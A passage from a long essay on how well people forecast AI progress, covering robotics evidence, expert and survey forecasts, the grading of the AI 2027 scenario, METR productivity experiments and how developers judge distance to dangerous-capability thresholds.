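Pretrained language models later changed his home subfield too. In 2017 a reinforcement learning system usually started with no knowledge and tried actions at random. Random actions work in a game that gives points often, but in Montezuma's Revenge the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring, so a random player hardly ever gets a reward to learn from.

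A language model starts from a much better position. Developers give it a mathematics problem with a known answer, let it make many attempts, reward those that reach the answer, and adjust the model to make similar attempts more likely. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 64 attempts, that chance is about 0.006% for a system that succeeds once in a million tries and 73% for a pretrained model that succeeds 2% of the time. Pretraining therefore allows a system that would otherwise have had nothing to learn from to get a useful reward on most problems.

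Progress in reinforcement learning now depended on how good the pretrained models were, how many problems with computer-checkable answers developers could collect, and how much computing power they would use on attempts. A specialist who kept watching Atari scores would have missed these changes. The reliance on automatic checking and repeated attempts also helps explain why AI reached the mathematics milestones before it could fold laundry like a shop employee. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds and try again immediately, whereas a robot has to fold a physical shirt and someone has to crumple it before the next attempt.

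### Why robotics is hard to read

Outsiders learn about robots mostly from videos, and companies choose which videos to publish. Rivière and Denain found that companies often speed up their videos, sometimes tenfold, and usually show a robot doing a task it was specifically trained to do. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on that lock. The robot's success rate across Holson's challenges was about 52%, and Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

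Viewers also can't easily tell whether the robot is acting alone. Brooks says that makers of humanoid robots show videos of the robots handling objects autonomously, but that a remote operator controls them in every live demonstration of this kind. Even a working commercial service can rely on human help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis blocked junctions across the city. The cars can cross a junction by themselves when its lights are out, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than Waymo's staff could answer them.

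Roboticists have few shared benchmarks that could settle such doubts. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* attributes this largely to the cost of proper tests, which need either a large simulation or real robots, and someone to put everything back in place after each attempt. One answer is RoboArena, in which volunteers run two robot-control programs on the same task and judge which did better. The results give each program an Elo rating, as in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this kind of tournament because it needs relatively few expensive trials and is harder to train for.

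However, an Elo rating measures only how a program compares with its rivals. A program rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, whether both handle shirts well or both drop most of them. The ratings can show which laboratory is ahead, but not how close robots are to human ability. Some teams have also gamed RoboArena by volunteering to judge other programs, then often leaving some of their assigned comparisons unfinished. This would distort the ratings if they dropped the comparisons they disliked.

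It is also unclear how much data will be available to train robots. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but there was no comparable record of robot arm movements. To teach a robot a task, an operator typically guides it by remote control hundreds of times. Holson estimates that each step towards handling more varied situations takes about ten times as much data, so days of collection become weeks or months. Anyone forecasting progress in robotics therefore has to guess how much companies will spend on collecting data and whether they will find a cheaper way to do it.

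Published success rates for robots vary widely. Physical Intelligence reports 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a figure from Stanford's AI Index that implies robots succeed at only about 12% of household tasks. These numbers can all be correct, because small chances of failure add up over a long task. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time is reliable enough to make a good video of a single step, but it will complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time.

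### What robots could do in 2026

To avoid relying on the videos alone, Rivière and Denain chose 14 concrete tasks and reviewed the evidence on each one's success rate, speed and cost, and on whether the robot could handle new objects and places. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or need a remote operator. Their grades date from February 2026.

| Grade | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |
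| Limited real-world trials | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables in a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

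All three tasks that mainly involve moving around had reached real users, but only one of the 11 that mainly involve handling objects had. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without harm, but a robot reaching for a glass can't. Warehouse picking is the exception among the handling tasks because the company can design the building around the robot.

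They consider speed a smaller obstacle than coping with anything new. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work while the owner is out. Companies rarely show their robots coping with anything new. Robots from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. This is impressive evidence of endurance, but it doesn't show that the robots could handle a household's mixed laundry.

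Brooks has judged the field for longer than anyone else here. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. People thought he was pessimistic at the time. In his January 2026 scorecard he concludes that the predictions held up pretty well but were, overall, a little too optimistic. He had predicted that a lab would demonstrate a robot carrying a package from a van to inside the front door in 2025 at the earliest, but no lab had done so by January 2026. He sees very slow progress in robot hands with fingers, although suction grippers have become much better.

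In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a later update, Brooks settles two more robotics predictions about 18 months early. He had said that before 2028 no one would deploy a robot to deliver packages indoors, or one to help old people with several physical tasks such as bathing and getting out of bed. He is now certain that both predictions will prove correct. Across his three subjects, 19 predictions remain open, seven of them in robotics and AI.

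Brooks's record is less impressive than it looks, because most of his robotics predictions take the form "no earlier than". A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2029, in 2080 or never. It fails only if the robot arrives before 2028, so slow progress makes him look accurate however wrong he was about the delay. Brooks acknowledges this, saying that robotic help for the elderly is really much further away than 2028. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. A few of his predictions could prove wrong if progress is either faster or slower than he expected, such as his prediction that dexterous robot hands will become generally available between 2030 and 2040.

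Brooks and Holson disagree about whether robots can learn dexterity mainly by watching. Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, because handling objects depends on forces that a camera doesn't record. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Holson partly agreed with Brooks until he watched a robot judge pressure from the way a knife bent and the bread gave way. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15. Physical Intelligence's results show that robots can do more with cameras than many roboticists believed, but the robot succeeded about half the time on tasks it had practised, so the results don't yet show that cameras are enough.

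Holson still expects a long delay between a demonstration and a product. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He thinks people make wildly wrong predictions when they confuse that time scale with others, such as the time it takes to deploy a technology. A specialist and a generalist can easily misunderstand each other if one is forecasting the first good video and the other the first useful product.

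In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. This forecast and Brooks's view of the coming decade could both be right, although they sound very different. Many robots, including some humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, and a robot could learn a new task from a video and still be too clumsy or unreliable to do it every day.

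The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has devoted a whole round to robotics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. An earlier question to the panel was about driverless cars. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected them to make 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, so it would have to double about once a year for six years to reach the experts' figure, or about every 15 months to reach the superforecasters'. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and said it would serve ten in 2026, which would also be a doubling in a year, although the number of cities is only a rough guide to the number of trips.

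The panel's definition of AGI covers only work that is mainly non-physical, so its AGI forecasts don't show what its members think about robots. AGI could arrive under that definition while robots still struggled with household tasks such as changing a duvet cover. HLMI covers physical work too, so someone who expects robotics to lag far behind should give a much later date for HLMI than for the panel's AGI.

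### Do different professions expect different things?

If people's fields strongly shaped their forecasts, different professions should give different answers. Economists are reputed to doubt that AI will advance quickly, while people in the AI industry are reputed to expect it. Murphy and colleagues tested this by comparing the panel's four groups of experts (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff) on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress.

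The four groups form six pairs, which gave 408 comparisons in total. The difference between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level in 32 of them (7.8%). If the groups all held the same views, about 20 would have been significant by chance. Murphy and colleagues consider 32 close enough to 20 to conclude that the groups do not differ systematically. The excess could well be due to chance, because the same people answered many of the questions, so one unusual group of respondents can produce several significant results at once.

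The result is good evidence against large differences but not against small ones. A comparison of two groups of about 70 people will more often than not miss a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation. Individual experts disagreed widely, and their profession doesn't explain most of that disagreement. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less.

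The four professions may agree because the facts that matter for these forecasts are public, and an economist who reads the news about AI can learn them as well as a computer scientist can. They may also agree because everyone, including most computer scientists, relies on the same hearsay. Only the outcomes can show which explanation is right. Accurate forecasts would mean that shared public information was enough, while forecasts that were badly wrong in the same direction would mean that all four professions made the same mistake.

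The comparison also doesn't settle whether specialists in one subfield can judge progress in another, because the panel has a single category for computer scientists, whether they work on robots, language, vision or theory. Roboticists could be far more accurate than language researchers about robots, and these results would not show it.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have asked specialists from several subfields the same dated questions about each other's work and then scored the answers. Such a study would be simple to design. Suppose language researchers get a Brier score of 0.20 on language questions and 0.30 on robotics questions, while roboticists get 0.26 on language and 0.24 on robotics. On each set, the outsiders score 0.06 worse than the specialists. Because both groups answer the same questions, the comparison is fair even if robotics is harder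 to predict than language. Averaging the two gaps also cancels out any general difference in forecasting skill between the groups.

The expert surveys come closest to testing this, because researchers from different subfields predicted when AI would reach the same milestones. But so few people answered some of the 2016 questions that perhaps only one or two of those who predicted when AI would fold laundry worked on robots. The much larger 2023 survey would be a better source once more of the predicted dates have passed.

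Specialists may have little advantage even in their own subfield. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 25 human experts which of two competing ideas from research papers had scored better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas from language research, a subfield they knew, the experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained for the task, and that could look up related papers, was right 64.4% of the time. Choosing between two published methods is a much narrower task than forecasting a subfield, and it is probably made harder by the fact that conference papers leave out most of the ideas that failed.

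## Are people who follow frontier models closely more accurate?

Many of the experts in the contests described so far follow AI as only one part of their job. A smaller group tries each new model within days of its release, knows the current record on most benchmarks, and argues about what will come next. These people ought to be the best at forecasting the coming year. They also tend to expect human-level AI soon, so their results help show whether that expectation comes from knowledge or enthusiasm.

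### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress up to the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

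Five of the questions were about benchmarks. On RE-Bench, the code a system starts with scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1, so a system that does better than the expert scores above 1.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real Python programs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
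| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 for the no-change forecast. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the record was 66.3%. It has since corrected the record to 72.6%, which doubles the miss to about 13 points.

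The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect because two errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The 24% starting score was also OpenAI's own measurement, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's measurements, in which o3 scored about 19%. The record therefore rose by about 22 points on Epoch AI's measure, while the median forecast was only 16 points above the published starting score.

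Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, where the record rose by 47 points and the median forecaster had expected 27. Only a few dozen people explained their answers. Some wrote that the benchmark was hard, without considering how quickly its scores had been rising. Others thought laboratories would avoid publishing a high score because it would suggest that a model could carry out real cyberattacks. They may have judged the models' abilities correctly but underestimated companies' willingness to report high scores.

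Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer, and a little over a third gave a usable one. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, close to the ideal of 80%. On a question about revenue, only 58% did. The benchmark figure is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because everyone was forecasting the same five results, and one more surprise like o3 could have fallen outside most people's ranges.

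### Why benchmarks were easier to call

The rest of the survey covered effects outside the laboratory. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. One was about the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
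| Cybersecurity risk rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy risk rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
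| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasts on the three risk questions that resolved had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of that score comes from the 30% forecast on weapons, where people underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology (see the next section).

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the old data explain at most about $3 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose nearly fivefold in the year.

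The forecasters were wrong in the other direction about public concern. They expected the share of worried Americans to become about five times as large, but it grew by roughly half. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters simply wrote down a small round number.

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on everything else. This contrast is partly because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, which limits how much a forecast can underestimate them, while revenue has no ceiling. One way to adjust for this is to convert the scores into odds, the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed. The Cybench forecast of 62% then becomes 1.6 and the result 4.6, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.8, compared with only 1.9 for revenue. In odds, the forecasts for OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified were off by factors of 1.8 and 1.7, and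 only the FrontierMath forecast was clearly more accurate than the revenue forecast.

Benchmarks are still likely to be easier to forecast than revenue or public concern, because they have a published history of scores and test models on tidy tasks with clear goals. Revenue also depends on what customers will pay, and public concern on what else people are worried about at the time. Epoch AI attributes the larger errors partly to a lack of good data to extrapolate.

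### Short and long timelines did equally well

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. Their mean accuracy score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

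Accurate short-range forecasts do not show that a forecaster's timeline is right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for HLMI, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030. But people who gave later dates for HLMI forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same argument would support their dates too.

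Some of the disagreement is about what a benchmark score means. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. Two people can agree that a model will score 80% on a coding benchmark next December and still disagree about how close that model is to doing a programmer's job, so another year of benchmark results won't settle the disagreement.

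The survey also can't show directly whether following AI closely helps, because it had no comparison group of people who don't. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides some indirect evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath record of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members expected. More than six months before that, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% by the end of 2025. The record was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so on this question AI Digest's respondents did much better than a broader group of experts.

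However, Todd follows AI closely too, and his forecast was far below the actual result. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, slightly less than the panel's median expert did.

Well-known followers of AI did well in the AI Digest rankings. Ajeya Cotra came third. According to the AI Futures Project, three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. However, the project listed only staff who had agreed to share their names, and any who did badly had less reason to agree.

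### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Cotra, who publishes her forecasts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reviewed those she made for 2025 and found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also greatly underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion. She noted that forecasters are usually criticised for the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating usefulness.

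In January 2026 she chose five kinds of task. For each, she described an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and published her verdicts in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Kind of task | Given about 80% | By 13 August | Given about 20% | By 13 August |
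| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
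| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

The two models' answers sometimes differed. Fable answered that AI had probably organised a children's party somewhere without anyone publishing it, while Sol answered that it probably hadn't. Fable also initially marked the four-minute film as done, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

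Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead of schedule, games a little ahead, and logistics and video roughly on time. A rough calculation supports her estimate. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of the year, and 60% of the period had passed by 13 August, so a steady pace would have produced three by then. There were four, a third more, if we count the visual novel and the mathematics paper.

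One task therefore accounts for the whole difference, and the mathematics paper is the most doubtful of the four. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. A wedding is hard partly because much of it is difficult to specify in advance.

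Cotra's most precise forecast, for the 50% time horizon, already looked too low by early March. In January the record was just under five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent progress had looked faster, so she set her median at 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the answer would be between about 15 and 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, but if it was right, one doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

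Todd made a similar mistake for much the same reason. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That is sensible for someone who can't tell which trend will hold, but the forecast will be too low whenever the fast trend continues, as it did here.

Cotra's revenue forecast may also be too low for the second year in a row. She forecast $110 billion for the three companies in December 2026, and Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached an annualised $100 billion by July.

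The annual State of AI Report also publishes its mistakes, which few people who comment on AI do. It graded 69 of its year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. How good this record is depends on how bold the predictions were.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecast as a story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, then speeds up AI research until the company has superintelligence by the end of the year. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for this to happen, but their median dates were later, so they expected reality to move more slowly than the story. Slower progress than the story depicts therefore doesn't by itself count against them.

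Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared what the AI 2027 scenario predicted for 2025 with what happened. For each quantitative prediction, the group divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
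| Valuation of $500 billion by June | Reached by October | Too fast |
| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Well behind | Too fast |
| Growth in computing power | Mostly on pace | Little |

Overall, the group estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The mean over the 15 individual predictions is higher, at 75%, but seven of those were about computing power, so the group preferred to average within each category first. The figure for time horizons also depends on the comparison. Progress was 104% as fast as in the authors' model and 66% as fast as in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

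The group marked most of the story's descriptions as accurate, including that AI agents were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Some of these descriptions were easy to get right. For example, the group concedes that the passage on how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it published the story. The story was clearly wrong about the leading company's head start over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months and the group now puts at zero to two.

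The group has revised its dates several times since. The milestone it uses most is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier in April 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

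Some of that shift came from new data on time horizons, and some came from Kokotajlo lowering the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. After seeing Opus 4.6, he cut it from three years to one, which is about 1.6 fewer doublings. At the four-month doubling time he was then using, that makes his forecast about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of his total revision.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought its dates slightly forward again and raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% of the story's. The forecasts changed much more sharply less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, because a company with such a system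 would prefer it to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

Their main reason was a study in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. In their most aggressive model, published in August, the chance of a factor that high by November was less than 4%.

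The AI Futures Project calculates that AI's contribution to AI research is now five months ahead of the story. In February it was one of the quantities furthest behind, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. When the group wrote the story, before METR's first experiment on the subject came out, it thought AI was already speeding up research noticeably in early 2025. A member later explained that the group's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for early 2025. Revised estimates of how much AI helps today have therefore changed both the grade and the dates.

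### How much does AI help now?

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work, even though this sounds much easier than forecasting. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run for METR between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their large open-source programs for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to choose any tool, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models.

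| Who estimated | Effect of AI on working time |
| --- | --- |
| Developers, before the work | 24% less |
| Developers, after the work | 20% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken the developers about 119 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took about 80. Their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points even after finishing the work. The machine-learning experts were off by 57 points, so knowing more about AI than a typical developer didn't help them.

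The experiment was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Even at the lower end, the developers' estimate would have been off by 22 percentage points. The slowdown may be specific to this setting, because the developers knew their programs extremely well and worked to high standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean AI is unhelpful elsewhere, or that later models wouldn't help the same developers.

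Later models probably did speed developers up. METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

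METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Developers who used several AI agents at once also had trouble recording their time, because they worked on something else while they waited.

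The developers had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 12% on the tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. So people may be able to rank tasks by how much AI helps even if they greatly overestimate the benefit.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much AI increased the value of their work, since people may use it for quick tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Those medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first experiment, which was under way at that time, found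 that AI slowed people down, although it studied a different group.

METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have corrected for an error they knew about, or overcorrected for it, and METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

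The November 2026 study that changed the AI Futures Project's dates has a firmer basis than people's impressions. It found, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic's models have gained about twice as much per month on the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That doubling is METR's central estimate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is a doubling plausibly due to AI. She works at METR but had no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

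The share of the acceleration due to AI is harder to establish than the acceleration itself, because Anthropic might also have used more computing power or hired more people. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate of 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR discloses this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If AI's share is 80% throughout METR's range, its contribution could be anywhere from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 2.4. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 for May 2026, so if the lower figure is right, AI's contribution didn't grow in the six months before they moved their dates.

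## How is the distance to a dangerous capability judged, and how well?

The pace of progress at Anthropic matters for safety as well as for timelines, because the company treats a doubling of that pace caused by AI as a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Developers set similar thresholds for biology. In OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, a model reaches the "high" level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Developers need some idea of how far their models are from these thresholds, because safeguards take time to build.

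Nobody can measure either ability directly. A company can't repeat its last year without AI to see how much slower it would have been, and no one would run an experiment in which novices try to make a weapon. To estimate the distance, people therefore define the threshold, choose a safer or cheaper test to stand in for it (a proxy), measure current models on that test, and then extend the trend or ask experts for a date.

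| Step | Biology | AI research | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Define the threshold | AI gives novices meaningful help | AI doubles the pace of progress | People disagree about what counts |
| Choose a proxy | A written test on laboratory problems | Software tasks of known length | A model passes without having the dangerous ability |
| Measure current models | Compare their scores with experts' scores | Find the longest tasks they complete | The test has too few hard tasks |
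| Estimate a date | Ask experts and forecasters | Extend the trend | The trend changes, or everyone makes the same mistake |

### A threshold of two

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical but still hard to apply. The company's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

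No existing method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, published three months later, has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the conclusion depends mostly on how the company treats uncertainty. A rule such as "act once there is a one in four chance that we have crossed the threshold" would have given a clearer answer than the factor alone.

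The evidence for the factor also has problems. An Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. A survey that asks whether AI can replace a researcher could therefore miss the threshold.

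Counting code avoids relying on opinion, but it measures how much code is written rather than how fast research advances. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up research by much less. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

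### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the most influential proxy for AI's ability to do research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because a score of, say, 62% on most benchmarks has no clear meaning outside the benchmark, while a horizon of two hours is easier to interpret.

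METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the average among those who succeed. An AI attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

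For example, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points give a curve with a *b* of about 0.8, on which GPT-5 had about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A model can therefore do some very long tasks well before it can do them dependably, and a forecast about horizons means little unless it states the success rate.

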